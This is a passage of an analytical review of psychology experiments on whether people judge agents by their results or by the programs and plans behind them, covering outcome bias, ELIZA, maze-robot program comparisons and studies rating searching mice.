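In another version of the fertiliser story, the worst option was to apply nothing. Participants now thought an ignorant Angie was much less likely to choose it than the middle option (*d* = 0.89). Johnson and Rips think this fits their view, because acting and doing nothing are different events in the world. But someone who wants red flowers and is thinking about fertiliser presumably believes that fertiliser works better than nothing, even if she cannot tell one formula from another. Participants who reasoned about her beliefs would therefore make the same prediction.

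In Experiment 3, which concerned responsibility, Jill now chose between shampoos with a 50% and a 30% chance of making her hair smell of apples. She always picked the likelier one, and her hair always smelled of apples. Johnson and Rips varied whether she knew the odds and whether she wanted the smell, did not care about it or wanted to avoid it. *Good decisions, good causes* had found that people hold agents less responsible for an outcome when their decision was not the best available. The 210 participants in the new analysis held an ignorant Jill more responsible when she wanted the smell than when she did not care (*d* = 0.37), as though they were crediting her with a good decision even though she did not know the odds.

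When Jill wanted to avoid the smell, participants held her more responsible than an indifferent Jill if she knew the odds (*d* = 0.44) but not if she was ignorant of them (*d* = 0.07). Johnson and Rips think participants explained the knowledgeable Jill's odd choice by supposing she had another motive, such as a lower price, which they apparently did not do for the ignorant Jill. This is good evidence against the curse of knowledge, since participants who had credited the ignorant Jill with knowing the odds should have looked for a motive in her case too. It is weaker evidence that they ignored her mind, because anyone who understood her ignorance could put the smell down to bad luck and would not need to invent a reason for her choice.

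In all three experiments, participants needed to know what the agent wanted, because the best shampoo depends on the agent's goal. The results therefore suggest that people can predict an agent's behaviour without considering its beliefs, but not that they can do so without considering any of its mental states. The results also don't establish how people rate agents, because they concern a shortcut in prediction.

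### The same decision with a different result

Ratings of decisions provide evidence of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate, and the operation succeeds in one version and kills the man in another. The students were told to judge the thinking that went into the decision, and they rated it from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 after a success and −0.05 after a death. Across seven such pairs of cases, they rated the successful decision higher 44.3% of the time, the failed one higher 9.3% of the time,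 and the two equally the rest of the time.

Unlike the sandwich robots, which behave identically but run different programs, the two physicians make the same decision on the same information but get different results. An intuitive behaviourist would expect people to rate the physician lower when the patient dies, and they do.

The bias even appeared when it favoured the worse decision maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing decks of cards for them both, with each red card winning them $20 apiece. One deck was ordinary, with equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. In two conditions, the classmate drew from the mystery deck, returned the card and then switched to the ordinary deck. Switching is sensible after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, but a mistake after a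 red card. The classmate who lost both times had therefore chosen better than the one who won both times. But of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the classmate make further choices for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 less.

A preregistered replication by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found a large effect. The 692 online participants each read only one version of the heart-surgery story. They rated the physician's decision at 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (*d* = 1.10). When the patient made the decision himself, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90 (*d* = 0.77). The original effects may have been smaller because Baron and Hershey's students read both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

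The two studies seem to differ on whether people endorse judging by outcomes. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes ought to count, and seven said no. Four of the eight also claimed to have ignored the outcomes, but the ratings of all four showed the bias. In the replication, most participants said they should take the outcome into account. Only 44 said they should not, and even they rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96). If people defend judging by results, and don't merely lapse into it, intuitive behaviourism looks stronger. However, Aiyer and colleagues asked the question after participants had rated the decision, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. Others may use "a bad decision" to mean one that turned out badly.

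Outcome bias shows that results affect people's judgements without showing that nothing else does. Participants in the replication put the decision on the "correct" side of the scale on average even when the operation failed and the patient died. They evidently gave some credit for a reasonable choice. Neither study included a group who read about the decision without learning the outcome, so it is also unclear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

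Some of Baron and Hershey's own findings are hard to reconcile with the view that people judge only by results. Forty participants rated a man's choice between a certain $20 and a 10% chance of $200, on a scale from −30 to 30. The choice to gamble received an average of 2.1 when he won the $200. The choice to take the $20 received 14.6 when he learned that the gamble would have lost, and 8.7 when he learned that it would have won. Baron and Hershey did not report a test of these comparisons, and the difference between 2.1 and 8.7 could be chance. But people who cared only about winnings would have rated the winning gamble well above the certain $20. The gap between 14.6 and 8.7 is also hard to explain on this view, because the man made the same choice and received the same $20 in both cases.

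A behaviourist could answer that choosing the gamble is itself behaviour. A passer-by who saw the man turn down $20 could think him reckless without knowing how he reached his decision. On this reading, participants were rating his choice together with his winnings, and both are observable. The reply is fair, so outcome bias cannot decide between the two hypotheses. Baron and Hershey varied what people chose and what happened to them afterwards, but never compared people who made the same choice, with the same result, by different methods.

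People sometimes look past what an agent accomplished. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues) compared how people and language models judged agents who worked together on a task. The models mostly went by how much each agent actually did, roughly as an intuitive behaviourist would. People also gave weight to effort, including effort an agent could have made but did not. Effort is different from output, but it is also different from a program, since someone can try hard with any method.

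### ELIZA and its users

The imitation psychiatrist that Block describes was ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It seems to be a striking case of people responding to outputs, because its conversation could be absorbing even though the program was very simple. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that the program looked for keywords in a typed sentence, split the sentence around them and put the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", for example, it could find "you" and "me", keep the word between them and return "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it replied with an empty remark or used something the user had typed earlier.

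The psychiatrist's role hid ELIZA's ignorance. A psychiatrist who hears about a boat ride and replies "Tell me about boats" presumably knows what boats are and has a reason for asking. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes Weizenbaum's later explanation that he needed a setting where ignorance would not destroy the illusion of understanding.

What the users' reactions show depends greatly on what the users knew. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, says that the secretary who asked him to leave the room had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew she was talking to a machine. He does not say whether she understood the keyword rules. She did not rate the program, and her request for privacy does not show that she thought it understood her, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

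Other users thought they were talking to a person. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes Weizenbaum's remark that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that the program was not human. Their reactions therefore can't show that people disregard a program they know to be trivial. First-time users had also agreed, on Weizenbaum's instructions, to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist. He told them never to leave the role, and the replies quickly got worse if they did.

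Weizenbaum's account of the illusion does not fit intuitive behaviourism well. He thought users kept up their sense of being understood by crediting the program with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability. If so, they cared about what lay behind the replies but guessed wrongly about it. He also expected the effect to disappear once people learned how such programs work. When someone explains a program plainly enough, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. An intuitive cognitivist would react this way. However, this was Weizenbaum's impression of his readers, and he did not measure their opinions before and after the explanation.

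A dispute from September 2026 followed a similar pattern. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described the activities of a group of AI agents as a history of "civilizations" that rose and fell. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that agents do what their code tells them to do, and the economist Christian Catalini pointed to their training. Both critics answered a story about behaviour with a claim about what had produced it. However, they are specialists and may pay more attention to programs than most people do.

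*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) surveyed a broader group of 975 people about 26 entities, including AI systems, animals and inanimate objects. Despite ChatGPT's fluent conversation, participants rated it as no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock. They may have been thinking about its program or its lack of a body, and they could still have rated the quality of its replies highly.

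## The view that people also judge the program

The studies of outcome bias did not compare agents that behaved alike but ran different programs. Such a comparison is awkward to set up because most people cannot read computer code, so Bigelow and Ullman taught their participants a small programming language. They then showed the participants pairs of robots in mazes, with each robot's program beside it.

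### How the experiments worked

The language consists of blocks that fit together on a screen, like the ones children use to learn programming. Three blocks move the robot: "move forward", "turn left" and "turn right". Three more check for an opening: "if path forward", "if path to left" and "if path to right". Each of these has a slot for the commands to follow if there is an opening, and an optional "else" slot for the commands to follow if there isn't. The last block, "repeat", runs whatever is inside it until the robot reaches the goal. If the robot tries to move into a wall, the program stops at once.

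Participants learned the language from 14 pages of text and example videos. Each block lit up as the robot carried it out, and small waves spread from the robot when it checked for an opening. Some of the examples showed programs failing. Participants then answered five questions, each with a picture of a maze and two programs, only one of which would solve it. In the first experiment, the 60% of participants who had never programmed answered 95% of these questions correctly, and the rest answered 96%. The questions were fairly easy, so these scores show that participants could follow a simple program, but not that they could analyse a complicated one.

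In the main trials, participants watched two videos, each about 5 to 30 seconds long, of robots running different programs in the same maze. Either both robots reached the goal or both failed. Participants then chose "the better program" without being told what "better" meant. They saw each program in only one maze, because Bigelow and Ullman worried that showing it in several would suggest that its performance elsewhere was what mattered.

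### Three ways to score a program

Bigelow and Ullman score each program *p* on three measures. Action Efficiency depends on the maze *m*:

Action Efficiency(*p*, *m*) = −|Run(*p*, *m*)|

Run(*p*, *m*) is the list of actions the robot takes, and the bars mean the number of actions in it. The minus sign gives faster programs higher scores. Checking for an opening counts as an action and takes as long as a move, so an observer could work out this score from the length of the video, without seeing the code.

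Representation Efficiency depends only on the code:

Representation Efficiency(*p*) = −|*p*|

Here |*p*| is the number of blocks in the program. Someone could count them without ever watching the robot move.

Generalization is the fraction of all the mazes in a set *M* that the program solves:

Generalization(*p*) = (1/|*M*|) × Σ Solves(*p*, *m*), summed over every maze *m* in *M*

Solves(*p*, *m*) is 1 if the program reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The number of possible mazes doubles with every square added to the grid, so a 10-by-10 grid allows about 10³⁰. Bigelow and Ullman therefore estimated the fraction from a random sample. They made the mazes with Prim's algorithm, a standard method that produces mazes without loops, and then opened a few extra gaps at random.

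The two programs below differ only in Generalization. They follow Bigelow and Ullman's description of one of their pairs, but the code itself is illustrative.

```
Turner:    repeat [ if path forward { move forward }
                    else { turn right, move forward } ]

Shuttler:  repeat [ if path forward { move forward }
                    else { turn right, turn right } ]
```

Suppose each robot starts at the closed end of a straight passage, facing a goal three squares away. The turner checks ahead, finds an opening and moves forward. It does this three times and reaches the goal after six actions. The shuttler does the same, because neither robot runs its "else" commands. Both programs therefore score −6 for Action Efficiency, and because each has five blocks, both score −5 for Representation Efficiency.

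Now suppose the passage bends to the right after three squares and the goal is two squares beyond the bend. At the bend there is no opening ahead, so the turner turns right, moves forward and carries on, reaching the goal after 11 actions. The shuttler turns right twice to face the way it came, drives back to the start, turns round again and goes up and down the passage forever. If the passage bends to the left instead, both programs fail. The turner turns right and drives into a wall, while the shuttler again goes back and forth.

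Bigelow and Ullman also describe a wall follower, which copes with all three passages and also has five blocks:

```
Wall follower:  repeat [ if path to left { turn left, move forward }
                         else { turn right } ]
```

This program solves any maze without loops, and it solved more than 90% of the mazes in their sample. But it is slow. In the straight passage it first checks its left, finds a wall and turns right. The passage is now on its left, so it checks again, turns left and moves forward. It repeats these five actions for every square, so it reaches the goal after 15 actions instead of six.

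| | Turner | Shuttler | Wall follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Actions in the straight passage | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Straight passage | solves | solves | solves |
| Passage bending right | solves | fails | solves |
| Passage bending left | fails | fails | solves |
| Generalization over these three mazes | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

A participant who watched the turner and the shuttler in the straight passage would see them do exactly the same thing. To prefer the turner for its wider abilities, she would have to read the "else" commands, which neither robot had used, and imagine a maze in which they mattered.

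### Choosing the better program

In Experiment 1, Bigelow and Ullman analysed answers from 198 people recruited online. Nine of the pairs differed on only one measure, with three pairs for each measure. Participants chose the faster program 96% of the time, the shorter program 89% of the time and the more general program 62% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and the preference was statistically significant for all nine pairs.

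The preference for faster programs fits both hypotheses, since speed is part of outward performance. The other two results are harder to explain if people are intuitive behaviourists, because the two robots in each pair took the same number of actions and reached the same outcome. In one Generalization pair, both robots drove forward until they hit a wall, but participants still tended to prefer the robot whose program would have solved more mazes elsewhere.

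A 62% majority is not large. It could arise if 24% of participants always spotted and preferred the more general program and everyone else guessed, or if every participant leaned slightly towards the more general program. The average would be the same in either case. With only nine pairs, some peculiarity of the chosen mazes or programs could also have affected the results. The 2022 conference abstract, *People’s evaluation of programs that drive agents' behavior*, seems to describe the same experiment, so it doesn't provide separate support. It mentions 200 participants and 18 pairs, and calls the third measure "semantic generalization".

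Experiment 2 used 60 pairs, 20 for each measure. Programs that match on two measures and differ on the third are hard to write by hand, so Bigelow and Ullman had a computer generate hundreds of thousands of programs at random, each with at most eight blocks, not counting an outer "repeat". The computer then searched for pairs with the right combination of scores, although Bigelow and Ullman had to accept near matches when the programs were meant to be equal in Generalization. Each participant saw only 15 pairs because people in a pilot study had tired after 15 to 20.

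Bigelow and Ullman again asked half of the participants to choose the better program. They told the other half that a program might solve many mazes besides the one in the video, and asked them to choose the program that "solves more mazes". They recruited 400 people and analysed the answers of 323. The table gives the share of choices that went to the faster, shorter or more general program.

| What differed between the programs | "Better program" | "Solves more mazes" |
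|---|---|---|
| Action Efficiency | .88 | .60 |
| Representation Efficiency | .66 | .44 |
| Generalization | .62 | .63 |

All six figures differ significantly from .50. The results for "better" repeat those of Experiment 1, except that the preference for shorter programs fell from .89 to .66. How strongly people prefer brevity evidently depends on the programs they see. Bigelow and Ullman say that when two programs differ only in length, the longer one usually contains obviously redundant code. So participants may have been objecting to pointless commands rather than favouring short programs, and the padding may have been harder to notice in the randomly generated programs than in the handmade pairs.

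Participants asked which program would solve more mazes were often wrong. They tended to choose the faster program, although the two would solve nearly the same number. They also slightly favoured the longer program, choosing the shorter one 44% of the time. People asked which program was better favoured the shorter one, but probably not because they believed it would solve more mazes.

The Generalization figures were almost the same under both instructions. Bigelow and Ullman take this as evidence that people who look for the better program already consider which would solve more mazes. If they are right, 62% understates how much people care about generality. Participants told to pick the program that solves more mazes did so only 63% of the time, presumably because many could not tell which one it was. Participants who preferred the more general program without being told to look for it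 would presumably have had the same difficulty.

### A correlation that did not appear

The difference in generality should be easier to see in some pairs than in others. If this interpretation is right and both groups were judging generality, the pairs in which most of one group found the more general program better should also be those in which most of the other group thought it would solve more mazes. Bigelow and Ullman compared the two groups' answers pair by pair and found no significant correlation. They had not expected one for the pairs that differed in speed or length, but they were surprised not to find one for the Generalization pairs.

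Two groups can have almost the same average but disagree about individual pairs of programs. Suppose there are only two pairs. The first group picks the more general program 80% of the time in one pair and 44% of the time in the other, while the second group picks it 46% and 80% of the time. The averages are 62% and 63%, but the groups disagree about which pair has a clear winner.

Bigelow and Ullman suggest that people may estimate something similar but not identical to Generalization, such as whether a program could solve more complicated mazes. This could explain why people often judge the more general program to be better. It does not fully explain the lack of correlation, because people asked which program solves more mazes might be expected to use the same rough estimate. The two groups may instead have used different clues that happened to favour the more general program about equally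 often.

The experiment could also easily have missed a moderate correlation by chance. There were only 20 Generalization pairs, and a correlation across 20 points has to reach about .45 to be statistically significant. After exclusions, each group gave about 40 answers per pair, so sampling error alone would typically put the percentage for each pair off by about eight points. For now, the experiment supports the claim that people tend to favour more general programs much better than it supports any claim about how they recognise them.

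### Short programs and short paths

Bigelow and Ullman took two of their measures from earlier work on how people write programs. *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues, 2018) used a game called Lightbot, in which players program a robot to walk around a landscape of blocks and switch on all the lights. In some versions, players can store a sequence of commands as a sub-process and call it repeatedly. A stored sequence counts towards the program's length once, and each call adds one instruction, however many actions the robot then takes.

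A short program can therefore send the robot on a long walk. In the first of the six puzzles, the shortest route takes 46 actions, which a player can compress into no fewer than 29 instructions using four sub-processes. Another program needs only 22 instructions because it sends the robot along a repetitive route of 87 actions. The longer route is the better choice for a player who wants an efficient program rather than an efficient robot.

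Sanborn and colleagues excluded anyone with programming experience, which left 164 participants in four groups. Two groups could not use sub-processes, so their programs were lists of actions. One of these groups received instructions to keep the list short and bonuses for doing so, and the other received neither. Both were good at finding short routes, with 61% of solutions as short as possible in the group with bonuses and 55% in the group without.

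The other two groups could use sub-processes, and again only one had instructions and bonuses for brevity. Both groups wrote shorter programs than the people who had to list every action, but their robots took longer routes. This happened even in the group without the bonuses, so Sanborn and colleagues concluded that people prioritize efficient programs over efficient actions.

Players have to drag every instruction into place, so they may keep their own programs short just to save effort and have no opinion about the length of anyone else's. But Bigelow and Ullman's participants preferred shorter programs even though they had not written the programs they compared. Saving effort also cannot explain one of Sanborn and colleagues' results. In two of the puzzles, people who had to list every action and had no bonus for brevity chose more repetitive routes than people with the bonus, even though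 these routes were longer and took more dragging. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that people find a repetitive route easier to keep in mind while planning.

Later work complicates their conclusion. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, asked people to write programs for ten new Lightbot puzzles and analysed the work of 171 participants. They compared several models of which programs people would write. A model based only on the number of actions predicted people's programs better than one based only on program length, even though participants earned larger bonuses for shorter programs. Correa and colleagues suggest that participants may have found a short route first and compressed it afterwards. But adding program length to the action-only model improved its predictions, so participants seem to have cared about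 both.

A third preference predicted people's programs better than the other two. Participants liked to reuse the same sub-process more than was needed to save space. In one puzzle, 59 people wrote a 13-instruction program that called a single sub-process three times and sent the robot on an 18-action route. Only one person wrote a program of the same length that called its sub-process twice and took 15 actions. In another puzzle, 19 people wrote a 16-instruction program and three wrote a 15-instruction program that produced exactly the same actions. The more popular program relied more heavily on one sub-process.

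Bigelow and Ullman defend counting blocks by citing Ho, Sanborn and colleagues (2018), *Human Priors in Hierarchical Program Induction*. They say it found program length adequate to explain people's behaviour when compared with more elaborate measures, but the paper concluded the opposite. Ho and colleagues showed 77 people animations of a Lightbot solution and asked them to reconstruct the program that had produced it, with a bonus for coming close. People's reconstructions were longer, on average, than programs that a computer had sampled from the reasonable ones that fitted the animation. Participants preferred a short main program that made repeated calls to a few long sub-processes. A model based only on length could not distinguish people's programs from the computer's in any of five tests, but a model that also included the program's structure could in all five.

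This mistake makes the reason for people's preferences between programs less certain, though it does not undermine the finding that they have such preferences. If people care about how a program is organised, they may prefer one of two programs with the same number of blocks. Bigelow and Ullman's language has no sub-processes, so a preference for reusing them could not have directly affected the results. But their programs could differ in other ways, such as how deeply "if" blocks were nested. Such differences could have influenced choices in the Generalization pairs, and might also help explain why the two groups disagreed about individual pairs.

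### Objections to the experiments

Participants spent much of the session learning to read code and then saw code next to every robot, so they could reasonably have concluded that the researchers wanted them to use it. Bigelow and Ullman accept that this may have biased people towards features of the programs, but reply that any experiment based on Block's lookup-table machine has to show the machine's behaviour alongside its program. Even so, the bias could still have affected the results.

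The problem is worse because participants had to pick one of the two programs. The visitor to the engineer's laboratory could say that neither sandwich robot was better, but a participant who thought two maze robots were equally good could not, and might well have used the code to break the tie. If many people did this, a large majority could favour the shorter program without anyone caring much about the difference. Allowing participants to answer "equally good", or asking how much they would pay for each robot, would better show how strong the preference is.

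Another objection is that the question was about programs, whereas intuitive behaviourism and intuitive cognitivism are about agents. A person might judge a program by its code because that is what a program is, and still judge a robot by what it does. To check this, Bigelow and Ullman ran a preregistered experiment, S1, in which 300 people answered questions about "agents" instead of "programs". Participants again preferred the predicted option more often than chance in every condition, and the change of wording made no significant difference for the pairs that differed in length or generality. This is a good reply to the objection about wording, but the emphasis on code remained, so the experiment does little to answer the first objection.

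People might also admire whoever wrote the program instead of the machine that runs it, and the reply that Bigelow and Ullman borrow from Block does not show whom their participants had in mind. However, a computer randomly generated the programs in Experiment 2, so they had no human author. A future experiment could tell half of the participants this. If those participants still preferred the more general programs, admiration for a clever programmer could not be the reason.

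Training in programmers' rules of style, such as "don't repeat yourself", is an unlikely explanation for the preference for short code, because most participants had never programmed and Bigelow and Ullman found similar results for people with and without programming experience. The preference could still come from a general dislike of padding, which people could have picked up from recipes or instruction manuals. Bigelow and Ullman suggest describing the robots' methods in ordinary language in future experiments, but point out that participants might then treat the description as an explanation made up afterwards, not as what drives the robot.

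Bigelow and Ullman present the work as a test inspired by Block, but Experiments 1 and 2 asked which robot was "better", not which was more intelligent. The results therefore don't bear directly on the debate about intelligence. People may have preferred the turner to the shuttler only because they found it more useful.

### Would people give up performance for a better program?

The nine "crossed" pairs, half of those in Experiment 1, might have shown how much people care about programs. In each, Bigelow and Ullman varied two measures in opposite directions and kept the third the same. For example, one program might be slow but solve many mazes while the other is fast but solves few, as with the wall follower and the turner in the straight passage. Participants who chose the slower program would be giving up visible speed for the code's ability to solve more mazes.

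Bigelow and Ullman collected these answers but did not analyse them. They explain that the measures have different units, so it is unclear how many blocks of code should count as much as one action. To find out, they would have to vary the difference in speed gradually and record the point at which people switched programs. This is a good reason not to calculate an exchange rate from nine pairs, but the raw percentages would still show whether many people ever chose the slower robot. The data from both main experiments are public, so another researcher could check.

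Without that analysis, the experiments show that programs matter when performance is equal, which counts against strict intuitive behaviourism. They do not show how much programs matter when performance differs. The figures of .88 for speed and .62 for generality mix how much people care about a feature with how easily they notice it. A difference in speed is obvious from the videos, whereas a difference in generality takes some working out, so the figures don't establish that people care more about speed.

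Bigelow and Ullman also made some decisions about Experiment 2 after collecting the data. They had preregistered that they would exclude people who failed an attention check or got at least two of five practice questions wrong. They later also excluded people who finished the experiment in under ten minutes or whose median time on a test pair was under ten seconds. These extra rules are sensible, because the median viewing time was 23 seconds and such people could not have watched the videos properly. Together, the exclusions removed 77 of the 400 participants.

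Bigelow and Ullman also dropped the pairs in which two robots failed at different speeds, because their measure of Action Efficiency only makes sense for a robot that reaches its goal. After preregistering the study, they added the statistical test that compares the two instructions. They report all of these changes, but choices made after seeing the data give researchers more chances to find a pattern. The result for Generalization is probably reliable, because Experiment 1 excluded only one person for answering too quickly and also found a preference of 62%.

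No other research group seems to have published a replication or critique, so all the direct evidence comes from one laboratory, one programming language and one kind of task. A maze is a convenient test because it has a clear goal and a program can solve it in a few blocks, but people might judge a doctor's reasoning or a chatbot's replies differently.

Bigelow and Ullman's participants saw the code, so they also did not have to infer the program from the agent's behaviour, as people outside the laboratory usually must. The reconstructions that Ho and colleagues collected suggest that people can make detailed guesses about a program from watching a robot, at least after some training, though their guesses reflect their own preferences about how programs should be organised. In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, Ullman and Bass used two studies with 4,528 participants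 to examine how people detect that someone else is following a script or acting automatically, a subject they call largely unexplored. If people often fail to detect this, they could care about programs as much as Bigelow and Ullman's participants did and still judge most agents they meet by their outputs.

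## The view that it depends on what the observer can see and work out

People can often infer something about the process behind an agent's behaviour without seeing it. On a mixed view, they judge the agent by that process when they can infer it and by the outcome when they cannot. For example, rushing to catch an infrequent bus seems more intelligent than running for an underground train when another leaves in three minutes (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2016, *Outcome or Strategy?*). An observer who does not know the timetables sees only two people running, and can judge them only by who gets there on time.

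An intuitive cognitivist could accept that people ignore programs they know nothing about. The mixed position is more specific. It implies that the same person will rely more on process or more on outcome depending on the information and mental effort available.

### Inferring a plan from a path

Inverse planning infers an agent's goal from its actions, whereas planning starts from a goal and produces actions (*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, 2023). In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) used inverse planning to model how people use an agent's movements to work out what it wants, believes and can see. Kryven and colleagues used it to model how people work out whether an agent plans well.

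Their example is a mouse looking for a treat in a maze. The mouse knows the layout but not where the treat is. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that it stands three steps from each of two doorways, one to a big room on its left and the other to a small room on its right. The treat is equally likely to be on any of ten squares, eight in the big room and two in the small one. The mouse can see a whole room from its doorway.

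If the mouse tries the big room first, it has an 80% chance of seeing the treat after three steps. Otherwise it must walk back and try the small room, for a total of nine steps. The average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2 steps. If it tries the small room first, the average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8 steps, so a mouse that plans well goes left.

Now suppose the treat is in the small room. A mouse that goes right finds it in three steps, and one that goes left needs nine. Before seeing the choice, an observer might think three explanations equally likely. The mouse may plan well without knowing where the treat is, in which case it goes left 95% of the time. It may somehow know where the treat is, in which case it goes right 95% of the time. Or it may choose at random. After seeing the choice, the observer finds the probability of each explanation by dividing the chance of that choice under that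 explanation by the sum of the three chances.

| Explanation | Chance of going right | If the mouse goes right | If the mouse goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans well, doesn't know where the treat is | .05 | 3% | 63% |
| Knows where the treat is | .95 | 63% | 3% |
| Chooses at random | .50 | 33% | 33% |

The mouse that went left took three times as long but is much more likely to be a good planner. An observer who judges the mice by their results will prefer the one that went right, but an observer who judges them by the quality of their planning will not.

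Kryven and colleagues' full model allows for several ways of falling short of a good plan. It gives each move a value *Q*, which is higher when the move brings the mouse closer to places where the treat may be and leaves it with good moves afterwards. The mouse then chooses a move *a* with probability

P(*a*) = exp(*Q*(*a*)/τ) / Σ exp(*Q*(*b*)/τ), summed over every available move *b*

The number τ sets the decision noise. If going left is worth 2 and going right is worth 1, a mouse with τ = 1 goes left 73% of the time, and a mouse with τ = 0.25 goes left 98% of the time. As τ grows, the choices become more random. The model can also make the mouse forget which squares it has checked and search them again, or give it correct knowledge of where the treat is. Kryven and colleagues use this knowledge to represent luck, because the mouse then finds the treat sooner than its search would justify.

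### Lucky mice and clever mice

Twelve participants in Experiment 1 watched 30 short films of mice searching mazes and rated each mouse from 1 (less intelligent) to 5 (more intelligent). Every mouse found its treat. Some mice that planned well found it quickly, while others that planned equally well had to search almost everywhere. Participants gave the lucky planners an average of 4.7 and the unlucky ones 4.6. They gave 3.9 to mice that went to the treat as if they knew where it was, and 1.6 to a forgetful mouse that moved at random.

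Knowing where the treat was seems to have lowered a mouse's rating. Mice with some decision noise were rated 4.1 without this knowledge and 3.5 with it. Mice that were also forgetful were rated 3.0 without it and 2.1 with it. The knowledge shortens the search, so it should have raised ratings if participants had cared mainly about results. The number of moves and revisited squares together explained 31.5% of the variation in ratings, while a ranking of how well the mouse planned explained 53.7%.

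The similarity between 4.7 and 4.6 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each average has a standard error of 0.11, so the data are consistent with a real advantage for luck of about 0.4 points. Participants also had little room to reward luck, because they already gave unlucky planners 4.6 on a scale that ended at 5.

In Experiment 2, Kryven and colleagues analysed the ratings of 30 people recruited online, who watched 40 films. About half of the films stopped after the mouse had chosen a room but before it found the treat. The average result was different this time: participants gave lucky planners 4.5 and unlucky planners 4.1, a statistically significant difference. Mice that headed for the treat as if they knew where it was received about the same ratings as good planners.

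This average concealed two styles of judging. Kryven and colleagues sorted participants by how closely their ratings followed the number of moves, the number of revisits and the quality of the planning. A statistical procedure favoured two groups over one or three. The larger group, with 19 people, judged by strategy, and the smaller group judged by outcome. (The paper's figures put the smaller group at either 8 or 11 people.)

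| What the film showed | Strategy group | Outcome group |
|---|---|---|
| Good planner, lucky | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Good planner, unlucky | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Mouse that seemed to know where the treat was | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Good choice of room, film stops early | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Poor choice of room, film stops early | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Forgetful mouse moving at random | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The outcome group rated lucky planners 1.54 points above unlucky ones, whereas the strategy group made no reliable distinction between them. When the film stopped early, the strategy group rated good choices 0.32 points above poor ones, while the outcome group rated both near the middle of the scale. People in the outcome group seem to have withheld judgment until they saw the outcome.

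Some of the contrast between the groups was inevitable, because Kryven and colleagues had sorted people partly by whether they favoured short searches. Participants' explanations are better evidence that the groups are real. When asked how they had decided, some mentioned how thoroughly the mouse had searched and others mentioned how long it had taken. Two raters read these answers and agreed that eight people had judged by outcome, and one of the sorting methods had placed exactly these eight in the outcome group.

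People who judge by outcome may still be guessing about the process. Kryven and colleagues suggest that people in the outcome group may have credited lucky mice with an invisible skill, such as a good sense of smell. If so, those people rated a fast mouse highly because they thought something inside it explained its speed. They were wrong about the mouse, but they still cared about the process. Kryven and colleagues also mention the belief in a just world, where people who do well must somehow deserve it. Neither experiment can separate these explanations.

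The strategy group's ratings do not refute intuitive behaviourism either, because a lucky planner and an unlucky one take different paths, and anyone can see where each mouse went. Bigelow and Ullman showed people robots that took the same path for different reasons, but Kryven and colleagues did not make this comparison with their mice. Their experiments show that many observers use an agent's visible choices to judge it, not just how quickly it succeeds.

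### Who judges by plans

In 2021, Kryven and colleagues reported three further experiments with the Maze Search Task, in which participants watched agents search and rated their intelligence. *Approximate planning in spatial search* describes a version in which people search for themselves, trying to reach the exit in as few steps as possible. The exit is equally likely to be under any hidden tile and appears only when the searcher can see the right room.

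Kryven and colleagues compared the ratings with two models. One gives higher scores to agents that do better by the time they reach the goal, and the other to agents whose moves are closer to an ideal planner's. Participants used both outcomes and plans. They also judged agents by their plans when they did not see the outcome, so the pattern in the shortened films of 2016 was not due to chance in one small sample.

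The weight each person gave to plans and outcomes correlated with their cognitive reflection, the tendency to stop and check a tempting first answer. Kryven and colleagues conclude that people judge by plans if they have enough context and mental resources, and by outcomes otherwise.

A plausible reason for the connection is that, to see that a mouse chose the right room, an observer has to work out which room to choose, and that may mean thinking several moves ahead. In *Attributed Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on five experiments, Kryven (2018) found that most participants could plan one to five decisions ahead. Better planners judged agents more by their efficiency, while weaker planners were more likely to judge by the outcome. In an eye-tracking study, participants who scored higher on separate tests of cognitive ability also planned further ahead. The thesis seems to include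 the experiments published in 2016, so it is not entirely independent evidence.

The mixed position predicts these correlations, but they could have other causes. Someone hurrying through an online study may both answer a reflection test carelessly and rate mice by the length of the film. People who are good at planning may simply think that intelligence consists of planning. To show that limited resources cause people to rely on outcomes, researchers would have to vary those resources. Kryven and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Olson and colleagues in which distracted adults saw lucky people as more likable. The result is suggestive, but it concerns liking, and people may like someone without thinking them clever.

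### Noticing that someone is following a script

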